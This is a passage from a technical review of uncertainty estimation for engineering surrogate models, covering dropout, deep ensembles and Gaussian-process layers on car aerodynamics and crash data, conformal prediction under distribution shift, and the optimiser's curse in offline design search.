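The sum is the spread across the passes, and 1/*τ* is a constant that accounts for noise. Tangsali and colleagues used 20 passes and reported only the spread.

The size of the spread depends on the dropout rate. If the rate is close to zero, the passes are nearly identical however wrong the network is. Finding a good rate for every layer by trial and error takes too many training runs, so Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, made the rates part of what the network learns. Training works by making small adjustments that reduce the error, which is impossible with a switch that is either on or off. They replaced the switch with a smooth version:

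$$d=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

Here *p* is the dropout rate, *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, *t* is a small constant, and *d* is how much of the signal is switched off. With *p* = 0.05 and *t* = 0.1, the values NVIDIA used at the start of training, a draw of *u* = 0.5 gives a *d* of almost exactly 0 and a draw of 0.96 gives 0.91. About 5% of draws give a *d* above one half. Since *d* changes smoothly with *p*, training can adjust *p* along with the network's weights.

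An extra term in the training objective pulls the rates towards 0.5, while fitting the data pulls them down. In a synthetic test by Gal and colleagues, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. In their formulation, the weight of the extra term shrinks as the data set grows. In NVIDIA's, the weight is a constant that someone has to choose, so learning the rates does not remove all hand-tuning.

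### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the simpler method of training several copies of a network from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement indicates its uncertainty. In the original method, each copy also predicts a variance, so the error bars include both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. NVIDIA's ensemble of five copies predicts only the field, so its error bars include only the disagreement between copies.

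Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because they have beaten dropout and similar methods in several independent benchmarks. The usual explanation is that separately trained networks settle on different solutions, while dropout produces variations on one. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

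### A Gaussian-process output layer

A neural network turns each point on the car's surface into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer converts them into a pressure. The remaining method replaces that last layer with a Gaussian process. In NVIDIA's version, a small extra network condenses the features into 17 numbers that serve as the Gaussian process's inputs. Using every training point would take far too much computation, so the software learns 1,024 representative locations for each output, called inducing points. The variance rises as the features move away from these points, on the same principle as in ordinary Gaussian processes.

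Another small network predicts the typical size of the remaining errors. NVIDIA interprets this scatter term as model discrepancy. The total variance is the sum of the two parts. The Gaussian-process layer has an advantage in the comparison because training fits part of its error bar directly to the errors, whereas the dropout and ensemble error bars have no such component.

The methods also differ in how much computing they take. The Gaussian-process layer needs one training run and one evaluation per car, dropout needs one training run and 20 evaluations per car, and the ensemble needs five training runs and five evaluations per car. With so few samples, the error bars from dropout and ensembles are noisy. For *S* independent, normally distributed samples, the relative standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(*S* − 1)), which is 16% for 20 dropout evaluations and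 35% for five networks.

### Why the error bars need not grow on an unfamiliar shape

Dropout measures how much a prediction changes when parts of the network are removed, and an ensemble measures how much the predictions of separately trained networks differ. Neither method compares the new car with the training cars. If five networks have all learned that air leaves the rear of a car in a certain way, they may all predict the same wrong pressure for an estateback, and the ensemble's uncertainty estimate will be low despite the error.

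The Gaussian-process layer measures distance between features, not between shapes. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, showed that a network can give unfamiliar inputs almost the same features as familiar ones. The training objective encourages this because it includes a penalty that falls as the features become more alike.

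They demonstrated the problem with networks trained to recognise small photographs of animals and vehicles. One version classified 93.6% of these correctly, but its uncertainty was no use for separating them from photographs of house numbers, with a score of 0.498 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A second version, constrained to roughly preserve the distances between inputs, scored 0.959. The two versions also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. NVIDIA added a penalty on feature distances to its training, but Tangsali and colleagues still warn that the variance may fail to rise.

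### Three levels of evaluation

Engineers use error bars for different decisions, and Tangsali and colleagues evaluate each use separately. At the case level, an engineer decides whether to accept the prediction for a car or run the solver, using the average error bar over the car's surface as the score. At the field level, the engineer wants to know where on the car the prediction is likely to be wrong. At the level of engineering quantities, the error bars apply to values such as drag or how far the structure intrudes into the cabin.

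If error bars are the right size, the root mean square of the standardised errors is 1. On new fastbacks it was 1.25 for the Gaussian-process layer, 3.05 for the ensemble and 4.27 for dropout, so all three methods' error bars were too narrow.

The remedy they tested is rescaling, which multiplies the error bars by a constant:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here *e* is the error and *σ* the stated standard deviation at each of *n* points on held-back cars. If the errors are typically three times *σ*, *s* is 3 and every error bar triples. The team calculated one factor for each output, using 100 fastbacks kept out of both the networks' training and the final test. The factors were 1.2 to 1.4 for the Gaussian-process layer, 2.6 to 3.4 for the ensemble and 3.6 to 5.0 for dropout.

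| Result on DrivAerStar | Gaussian-process layer | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, fastbacks, before rescaling | 90.0% | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, after rescaling | 94.9% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Notchbacks, after rescaling | 92.7% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Estatebacks, after rescaling | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Rank correlation of error and error bar within a fastback | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
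| Separation of notchbacks from fastbacks (0.5 is chance) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Separation of estatebacks from fastbacks | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

On familiar shapes, rescaling brought all three methods within half a percentage point of 95%. The Gaussian-process layer was closest before rescaling, but this had little to do with the Gaussian process itself. On average, its distance-based standard deviation was only about a tenth of the total. Because standard deviations combine as squares, nearly all the interval width came from the network that predicts leftover errors. An ensemble with a similar network might have started equally close to 95%, but the study did not test one.

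Within a single car, the error bars from all three methods were a useful guide to where the errors were. They were widest around the rear edge of the roof and the adjacent pillar, where the pressure errors were also largest. This was true of dropout even before rescaling, when its intervals were about a quarter of the proper width, because multiplying them all by a constant does not change where they are widest.

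Results for whole cars were weaker. None of the methods could reliably distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks, though this may matter little because pressure errors on notchbacks were only 4% to 5% larger. On estatebacks, the ensemble's pressure errors were 35% larger than on fastbacks, but its error bars were only 11% wider. The other two methods' error bars also widened less than their errors grew. The ensemble's coverage on estatebacks was 94.7%, but that figure averages pressure with three components of friction, whose errors grew much less. Tangsali and colleagues also used the error bars to choose which cars to send back to the solver, which brought an improvement they describe as modest.

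### From surface pressure to drag

Drag is a sum over the whole surface. Suppose two patches of the car each contribute to the drag, and the error in each contribution has a standard deviation of 3 counts. The standard deviation of the total depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the two errors:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{3^2+3^2+2\rho\times 3\times 3}$$

If the errors are independent, the answer is 4.2 counts, the square root of the sum of the squared error bars. If they always occur together (*ρ* = 1), the error bars add up to 6, and if they always cancel (*ρ* = −1), the total is 0. An engineer who has only the two separate error bars cannot know which total is right.

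The discrepancy grows with the number of patches. For *n* patches with equal error bars and the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, the true standard deviation is √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) times the value that assumes independence. With 10,000 patches, a correlation of only 0.05 makes the true standard deviation 22 times as large. Real surfaces are more complicated, because an overestimated pressure adds drag on a forward-facing patch and removes it on a rear-facing one.

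Tangsali and colleagues calculated the drag uncertainty in two ways. The first assumed that errors at different points are independent. The second computed the drag from the complete field given by each dropout pass or ensemble member, then measured the spread of the results. For the ensemble, the second method gave standard deviations 15 to 22 times as large as the first, depending on the body style. For dropout, they were only about 1.1 times as large, which suggests that the differences between dropout passes mostly cancel over the surface. The Gaussian-process layer provides an error bar for each point but no complete alternative fields, so only the first method could be used.

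Neither calculation reliably identified the cars with the largest drag errors. The published results also don't show how often the error bars contained the true drag, so it is unclear whether even the larger ones were large enough. In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) predict an interval for total drag directly, instead of deriving it from the field, and correct it with conformal prediction.

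A more accurate pressure field does not guarantee a more accurate drag prediction either. On fastbacks, the first network alone had a relative pressure error of 0.231 and an average drag error of 4.4%. Averaging the ensemble's five networks reduced the pressure error to 0.208 but raised the average drag error to 5.7%. The drag error depends on how the errors in the field add up over the surface, so a field with smaller errors can still give a less accurate total.

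### Aerofoils at unseen angles

On AirFRANS, the team trained on angles of attack from −2.5 to 12.5 degrees and tested up to about 2.5 degrees beyond each end. Within the training range, the error bars were nearly the right size before any rescaling, with root-mean-square standardised errors of 1.09 for the Gaussian-process layer and 1.18 for dropout. Dropout therefore does not always need the large correction it needed on cars.

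After rescaling on familiar angles, the figures at the unseen angles were 4.66 for the Gaussian-process layer and 2.05 for dropout. Both methods were badly overconfident even a short way outside the training range. Dropout's smaller figure is not much of a success, because its predictions were already poor at familiar angles. Its average relative error was 0.181 there and 0.191 at unseen angles, while the Gaussian-process layer's error rose from 0.085 to 0.150.

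The error bars widened at the unseen angles, but proportionally less than the errors grew. Rescaling cannot correct this, because it multiplies the bars for familiar and unfamiliar cases by the same factor. The distance-based part of the Gaussian-process variance still separated unseen angles from familiar ones well, scoring 0.91 against 0.77 for dropout. An engineer could use this part of the variance to decide when to run the solver, but not to estimate the likely size of the error.

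### Crash runs with large errors and ordinary error bars

The team trained the crash surrogates on 135 simulations, used eight more to choose and rescale the models, and kept seven for the final test. Engineers care most about how far the structure pushes into the cabin, so the team measured displacement at 185 points on the driver's and passenger's sides. The typical error was 30.5 mm for dropout and 59.5 mm for the Gaussian-process layer, compared with 31.6 mm for a network with no uncertainty method. Rescaling raised the share of true displacements that fell within the 95% intervals from 46.4% to 98.1% for dropout and from 83.1% to 93.3% for the Gaussian-process layer.

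Those averages conceal a serious failure in two of the seven runs, where rebound of the structure dominated the motion. The Gaussian-process errors in those runs were 3.54 times as large as in the other five, but the rescaled error bars were the same size. Dropout's errors were 1.77 times as large, but its rescaled error bars were 17% narrower. Both designs had component thicknesses within the range used for training, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would probably have missed them.

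Two runs are too few to show how often this happens. The coverage figures also come from only seven separate crashes, although they include more than 32,000 combinations of point, moment and run.

### Dropout against a ten-member ensemble

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) compared concrete dropout with an ensemble on a much simpler problem, a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The study simulated 90 designs that differed in the thickness of two components, using 85 for training and five for testing. It evaluated the error bars at one point on the front of the beam, at 101 moments during the impact. Chavare worked independently of any employer, but the study is not fully independent of the NVIDIA study, because Chavare used NVIDIA's network and software and supplied the crash data for the NVIDIA study.

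| Result on the bumper beam | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Coverage of intended 95% bands | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average width of the bands | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |
| Training runs | 1 | 10 |
| Training time | 2.6 hours (T4 chip) | about 10 hours (A100 chip) |
| Evaluations per design | 50 | 10 |

The ensemble was more accurate but greatly overconfident. The A100 is also faster than the T4, so the hours understate how much more computing the ensemble used.

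Chavare attributes the narrow bands to a shared error. Nine of the ten networks had almost identical test errors, between 2.45% and 2.50%, and on two test designs their predictions nearly coincided but were wrong in the same direction. If every network predicts a displacement about 5 mm too small, that error does not widen the bands. Coverage on these two designs was 5% and 6%. On the other three it was 65% to 67%, largely because the tenth network had trained badly and its predictions widened the bands.

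Dropout's 100% coverage is less conclusive than it looks because successive moments in one crash are closely related, so the 505 moments amount to only five tests. Full coverage could also mean that the bands are too wide, although at about ±4% of the peak displacement they are narrow enough to help compare designs.

Chavare argues that dropout's bands were widest where the network was least accurate, but the published numbers support this only weakly. The design with the largest error had the widest band, but the two designs with the smallest errors had wider bands than two of the other three. Those other three designs each have a component between 2.62 and 2.79 mm thick, although the study's stated range ends at 2.6 mm. If that range is correct, they are mild extrapolations. Dropout's average error was about 40% larger on these three designs than on the other two, yet its bands were slightly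 narrower. The ensemble's bands were more than three times as wide on the same three designs, mainly because one of its members was badly trained.

In both studies, the raw disagreement within an ensemble was too small to use as an interval. Bands intended to cover 95% of the true values covered 68% on familiar cars and 42% on the bumper beam. Both studies also conclude that accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate error bars, and that engineers have to measure coverage on held-back simulations. On DrivAerStar, rescaling the ensemble's bands was enough to bring coverage on familiar shapes to 95%. Chavare did not rescale the bands for the bumper beam, where a single factor would have been less effective because some bands needed far more widening than others.

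Before rescaling, dropout gave 100% coverage on the bumper beam but about 46% at the cabin points in NVIDIA's crash test. The bumper beam is a simpler problem, with two varying thicknesses instead of 33. Chavare also started from a higher dropout rate (0.10 against 0.05) and gave ten times as much weight to the term that keeps the rates from falling. NVIDIA selected its dropout crash model for accuracy early in training, when the rates were still changing. Any of these differences could affect the width of the bands, and neither study tested them separately.

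## Prediction intervals tested outside the training conditions

In NVIDIA's tests, rescaling the error bars using held-back cars brought coverage close to 95% on similar cars, but without any guarantee. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, makes a similar adjustment with a guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests how reliable these and other intervals remain when engineers use a model outside its training conditions. It compares 12 methods on seven datasets at three levels of shift.

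### How split conformal prediction works

Split conformal prediction is the simplest version. The engineer fits a surrogate to one part of the data and keeps the rest as a calibration set of *n* cases. The surrogate predicts each calibration case, and the engineer sorts the absolute errors, called residuals, from smallest to largest. For intervals that should miss a share *α* of true values, the half-width is the residual with rank

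$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Every new prediction gets an interval of plus or minus that residual.

For 95% intervals, *α* is 0.05. With 99 residuals, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the engineer takes the 95th smallest. With 19 residuals, *k* is 19 and the engineer takes the largest. With 18, *k* is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, rounded up to 19. There is no 19th residual, so only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee.

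The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new case's residual is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. With 99 calibration cases, it has a 95 in 100 chance of being among the 95 smallest of the 100 residuals. This holds however accurate the surrogate is, so a poor surrogate gives wide intervals but not low coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the full proof, which also shows that coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1).

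The "+1" in the formula matters in small samples. Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that with ten calibration cases and a 90% target, taking the ninth smallest residual gives coverage of only 9/11, or 82%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. Coverage from any one set varies around 95%, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points for a set of 99 independent cases and 4.8 points for a set of 19.

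### Intervals that vary in width

Split conformal prediction gives every case an interval of the same width, even if some cases are much harder to predict than others. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) introduced a method, CQR, that starts from a model predicting a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome, such as the 2.5% and 97.5% points. The band between them is wider where outcomes vary more, but on its own it may cover far too few outcomes.

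CQR corrects the band using a score for each calibration case:

$$E=\max(\text{lower}-y,\; y-\text{upper})$$

Suppose the band for a concrete sample runs from 20 to 30 megapascals (MPa). A measured strength of 33 gives a score of 3, and a strength of 26, inside the band, gives −4. The engineer takes the score with rank *k* and moves both ends of every band outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative. In a simulated example with a 90% target, CQR and split conformal prediction both covered about 91%, but the average width was 1.99 for CQR and 2.91 for split conformal prediction.

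### Weights for shifted inputs

Exchangeability fails when the new cases come from different conditions. One kind of change, called covariate shift, alters how often each input occurs but not how the outcome depends on it. For example, a power plant may face more hot days while its output at a given temperature stays the same.

Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this by giving each calibration case a weight, the probability density of its inputs under the new conditions divided by the density under the old ones. The new case also gets a weight, but its residual is unknown, so they treat it as infinite. The half-width is the smallest residual at which the accumulated weight reaches 95% of the total.

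If the new case alone holds more than 5% of the total weight, no finite residual reaches 95% and the interval is infinite. Lawal and colleagues call this abstention. It happens when

$$w(x_{\text{new}})>\frac{1}{19}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i).$$

With equal weights, this reduces to the rule that 18 residuals are too few. Unequal weights can cause abstention even with a larger calibration set. Suppose 90 of 100 calibration cases have a weight of 1 and the other ten have a weight of 20, for a total of 290. A new case with a weight of 20 raises the total to 310 and accounts for 6.5% of it, so the method abstains.

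A common summary of how much information the weighted cases contain is the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In this example it is 290²/4,090, so the 100 cases are worth about 21 equally weighted ones.

The largest weight alone can exaggerate how much a shift reduces the effective size of the calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a shift in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Older bounds based on the largest weight treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi shows that the size of the random error depends instead on the average squared weight, which is only about 1.2 in this example because few cases fall in the high-weight region.

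Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 NASA measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after they resampled the test cases to favour certain conditions. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and using weights estimated from the inputs raised it to 91.0%.

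### Seven datasets and three levels of shift

Lawal and colleagues chose public datasets in which the shift corresponds to a real engineering decision, such as predicting the long-term strength of concrete from early tests.

| Dataset | Quantity predicted | Training conditions | Hard-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
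| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Froude number (scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
| Naval | Wear of a ship's turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Turbofan | Remaining life of an engine | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide, from a low-cost sensor | Before 1 December 2004 | From that date |

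In the first five datasets, hard shift means extrapolation, because the test values of the shift variable lie entirely outside the training range. In the other two, the training and test inputs overlap, but their relationship to the outcome changes (conditional shift). For instance, winter conditions and ageing changed how sensor readings related to carbon monoxide.

For the test without shift, the team split the training conditions at random. For soft shift, they assigned each row to training with a probability that falls as the shift variable rises, from 82% at one standard deviation below the average to 18% at one standard deviation above. The test set favoured high values but still overlapped the training data. The turbofan data had no suitable variable, so the team instead put only a fifth of the engines with the new fault type into the training set.

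The 12 methods include Gaussian processes, dropout, deep ensembles, quantile models and four conformal methods. The team tuned them using only training data, because engineers do not have outcomes from future conditions. They chose most settings by the Winkler score, which for a 95% interval is its width plus, if the outcome falls outside it, 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. The score therefore penalises both very wide intervals and narrow ones that often miss. The weighted method also used the test inputs, but not the test outcomes, to estimate its weights.

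### Coverage without shift, and a mistake in splitting the data

Coverage without shift was close to the target for most methods, and for the four conformal methods it was at least 0.946 on every dataset. The table gives averages over the seven datasets. Widths are fractions of each dataset's range of outcomes.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
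|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
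| Quantile neural network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CQR | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted CQR (finite intervals only) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Boosted quantile trees had a coverage of only 0.81 on their own, but 0.96 with conformalized quantile regression (CQR). *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) had already shown on random splits that conformal prediction can correct the intervals of poorly calibrated methods.

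An ordinary data-splitting mistake can break the coverage guarantee even without a shift. The turbofan dataset has many rows for each engine, and the main experiment kept each engine's rows together in either training or calibration. When Lawal and colleagues split the rows at random instead, the surrogate was trained on other rows from the calibration engines, so its calibration residuals were too small. The coverage of split conformal prediction on new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90 overall and from 0.90 to 0.78 in the worst band of remaining life. The intervals were also about a quarter narrower, which could be mistaken for an improvement if coverage on new engines was not checked.

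### Soft shift and subgroup coverage

Average coverage fell only modestly under soft shift, but it was lower in some parts of the test data. The team split each test set into bands, such as ranges of concrete age, and measured coverage in each band with at least 15 cases. For most methods, coverage in the worst band was 0.05 to 0.10 below the average. Some of this gap would arise by chance, since the lowest of several noisy figures tends to fall below their mean. But chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because the gap was only about 0.04 for the conformal Gaussian process and weighted CQR on the same datasets.

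Weighted CQR achieved its coverage partly by abstaining. It abstained on 76% of yacht cases, 54% of energy cases and 26% of concrete cases, where the effective sample sizes were 7, 12 and 38. On the four datasets with effective sample sizes above 120, it abstained on at most 1%. Its coverage figures exclude the abstentions, whereas ordinary CQR has to give an interval for every case. Comparing the two methods' coverage therefore unfairly favours weighted CQR.

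Poor weight estimates did not cause the abstentions. On six datasets, the team knew the true weights because they had created the shift themselves. The method abstained on 28% of cases with the true weights and 26% with estimated weights.

### Hard shift

Under hard shift, mean coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. The type of shift mattered more than the method. Their coverage averaged 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets and 0.81 on the two with conditional shift. The conformal Gaussian process had the highest overall mean, 0.75, but its coverage was 1.00 on concrete and 0.32 on yachts. A test detected no consistent ranking of the methods by Winkler score (*p* = 0.63), but with only seven datasets it could easily have missed a real difference.

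Coverage fell most where the predictions became much worse. Typical errors grew 1.4-fold on the power plant dataset and 70-fold on the yacht dataset. Across the 77 combinations of method and dataset, error growth and coverage loss had a rank correlation of 0.74.

Weighted CQR abstained on 85% of hard-shift cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining there is reasonable, because the calibration set contains no cases from the new range. The method still gave finite intervals for about 3% of the older concrete samples, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. It should have abstained on these samples too, because their true weight is infinite, but the classifier that estimates the weights always returns a finite number.

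The effective sample size, which Lawal and colleagues recommend monitoring as a warning sign, can be misleading under hard shift because it depends only on the calibration cases. The method abstained on every case in the naval dataset, where the effective sample size was 86, but on only 26% of cases in the concrete dataset under soft shift, where it was 38. An engineer would also need to compare the new case's weight with the calibration total, as in the abstention rule above.

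### Why the intervals failed

Tree-based models divide the inputs into regions and predict from the training cases in each one. Beyond the training range, they keep using the outermost region, so neither the prediction nor the width of the interval changes. In one run on the energy data, a quantile forest and CQR predicted an average heating load of 22.8 for buildings with 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%. The true average was 25.4. Coverage was between 0.02 and 0.04 for all the tree-based methods on this dataset, and zero on the yacht data. Conformal calibration could not correct this, because it widens the bands by an amount calculated from cases where the predictions were still good.

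A Gaussian process's error bars widen away from the data, by an amount that depends on the kernel. With the smooth kernel (*p* = 2), the Gaussian process covered every naval case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Tuning replaced this kernel with ones for rougher functions, and coverage fell to 0.80. For the conformal version, the same change lowered coverage from 1.00 to 0.54, but on the energy data, changing the kernel raised it from 0.25 to 0.72. The calibration data could not show which kernel was better, because they contained no cases from the new range.

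The deep ensemble's intervals tended to be wider for cases with larger errors (the median rank correlation was 0.65), but their average coverage was only 0.60, so they were too narrow overall. Rescaling them might help if the engineer had outcomes from the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a scaling factor calculated from the training conditions would work. In NVIDIA's aerofoil test, such a factor left the error bars much too narrow at unseen angles.

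Tuning helped only when the test data resembled or overlapped the training data. The rank correlation between improvements measured during tuning and improvements on the test set was 0.33 without shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned version beat the default settings 49% of the time.

### What theory rules out

Suppose two kinds of concrete have identical strengths up to 28 days, but one gains another 10 MPa afterwards and the other gains 30. An engineer with data only up to 28 days would calculate the same interval for both, and an interval of ±5 MPa cannot contain both later strengths. A wider interval could still fail for a third kind of concrete. Without some assumption about how concrete ages, only an infinite interval can guarantee coverage.

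*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that, even when the old and new inputs overlap, an engineer who knows neither the weights nor how the outcome depends on the inputs cannot have both a finite-sample guarantee and intervals of finite average width if the outcome can be any real number. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) explains that this result does not apply when the weights are known, because knowing them rules out many of the possibilities on which the proof relies. An engineer who estimates the weights can still build intervals whose coverage approaches the target as the data grow.

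Tibshirani and colleagues cite a related result that any method guaranteeing coverage at every individual input, for all distributions, must give intervals of infinite average width at almost every input.

Conditional shift also cannot be detected from the inputs alone, because the change is in how the outcome depends on them. Weighted CQR covered 97% of the turbofan cases and 95% of the air-quality cases for which it gave finite intervals, but no theorem guaranteed this coverage. In one run on the air-quality data, the Gaussian process covered at least 93% of held-back hours from before December, but only 69% to 74% in each month from December to March. Detecting this fall would have required readings from a reference instrument.

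### What better methods could fix

Abstention under soft shift looks more tractable because the data contain some relevant cases, though too few. *KMM-CP* (2026) proposes a new way to estimate the weights when the inputs overlap. The test with true weights suggests that better estimates alone would not have reduced abstention on these datasets. Lawal and colleagues suggest methods that accept a small, controlled loss of coverage to reduce abstentions, or that assume errors change smoothly along the shift variable.

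*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that guarantees coverage in each of several groups, provided the engineer names the groups in advance and the data are otherwise exchangeable. The engineer could use it for bands of concrete age within the training range, but not for ages with no data.

Lawal and colleagues argue that beyond that range, engineers need information from outside the training data, such as a physical constraint (for example, a known limit on how strength changes with age) or a few measurements from the new conditions. They also suggest choosing kernels and networks whose extrapolations agree with known physical trends, instead of relying on scores from the training conditions. They did not test either approach.

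### Are interval methods mature?

Lawal and colleagues, in their introduction, call the methods for producing prediction intervals "now mature and widely used" in reliability and surrogate modelling. This is fair for the conformal methods on data like their training data, where they have a proven coverage guarantee and met it almost exactly. They also note that engineers most need predictions where training data are scarce or absent. In those conditions, intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained between 40% and 75% on average. Weighted CQR did better, mainly by not always giving an interval.

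The study is a preprint, and several of its references are still marked for verification. Each dataset has only one shift variable and one threshold, and the soft shift has only one steepness. Three datasets come from simulators and one from towing-tank tests, and only the air-quality data follow a device in the field over time. The team limited training to 3,000 rows and tried at most 12 settings per method. Repeating each test with five random seeds shows that coverage falls consistently on these datasets, but not how far it would fall on others.

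Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) found the same pattern in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, which tested ten methods for predicting numerical quantities from images. The eight datasets included medical scans and satellite photographs. On the datasets without a shift, prediction intervals with a 90% target covered almost exactly that share of the true values. When they trained networks on images of 50 to 150 cells and tested them on images of 1 to 200, even an ensemble that also predicted variances covered only about 59%. In intermediate versions, coverage fell step by step as they narrowed the training range towards 50 to 150 cells. This was a test of graded shift in regression, although Lawal and colleagues describe earlier work on graded shift as confined to classification.

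Withholding predictions for images that looked unlike the training data improved the results, but many of the remaining intervals were still too narrow.

*SteelAgent* (2026) used CQR with a 90% coverage target to predict the tensile strength of steel. Coverage was as high as 91.0% on some held-out data but fell to 37.6% when the test cases came from a data source absent from the training data. The average interval width stayed between 357 and 412 MPa throughout, so it gave little sign of the drop in coverage.

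## Searching a trained surrogate for the best design

Lawal and colleagues fixed each shift in advance, for instance from young concrete to old. An optimiser creates its own shift by moving towards designs with high predicted performance. In offline model-based optimisation, the engineer trains a surrogate on a fixed dataset of past designs, searches it, and only then builds or simulates the result, so no new simulations correct the surrogate during the search. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists protein engineering and materials discovery among the uses.

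### The optimiser's curse

An offline search overestimates how good its chosen design is, even when the surrogate's predictions are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the surrogate's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%. The engineer picks the design with the highest prediction, which is the one with the largest positive error. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the chosen design looks, on average, about 3.24 × 2% = 6.5% better than it is. The average overestimate is 3.1% with 10 candidates and 9.7% with a million.

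Calibrated error bars do not prevent this. The 95% intervals would be ±3.9%, and about 95% of the 1,000 intervals would contain the true value. But the interval for the apparent best design would almost never contain it, because that would require all 1,000 errors to stay below +3.9%. The probability of that is 0.975 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 100 billion.

Real differences between designs reduce the exaggeration. If true performance also varies with a standard deviation of 2%, the apparent best is predicted to be 9.2% above the mean, and on average half of that lead is real. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each prediction towards the mean, here by half. When all the errors have the same standard deviation, shrinking corrects the forecast but does not change which design ranks first. Correlation between the errors also reduces the exaggeration, because an error shared by all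 designs does not change their ranking. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the 6.5% in the first example falls to about 2%.

### How gradient search makes it worse

The curse applies even to a fixed list of candidates. Searches on neural surrogates often construct new designs instead, and Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, describe the simplest way of doing so, gradient ascent:

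$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\nabla\hat f(x_t)$$

Here *f̂* is the surrogate and *α* is the step size. At each step, the software calculates how the prediction changes with each input, then moves all the inputs in the direction that increases the prediction fastest. The calculated slope combines the true slope with the surrogate's error, so the step follows both.

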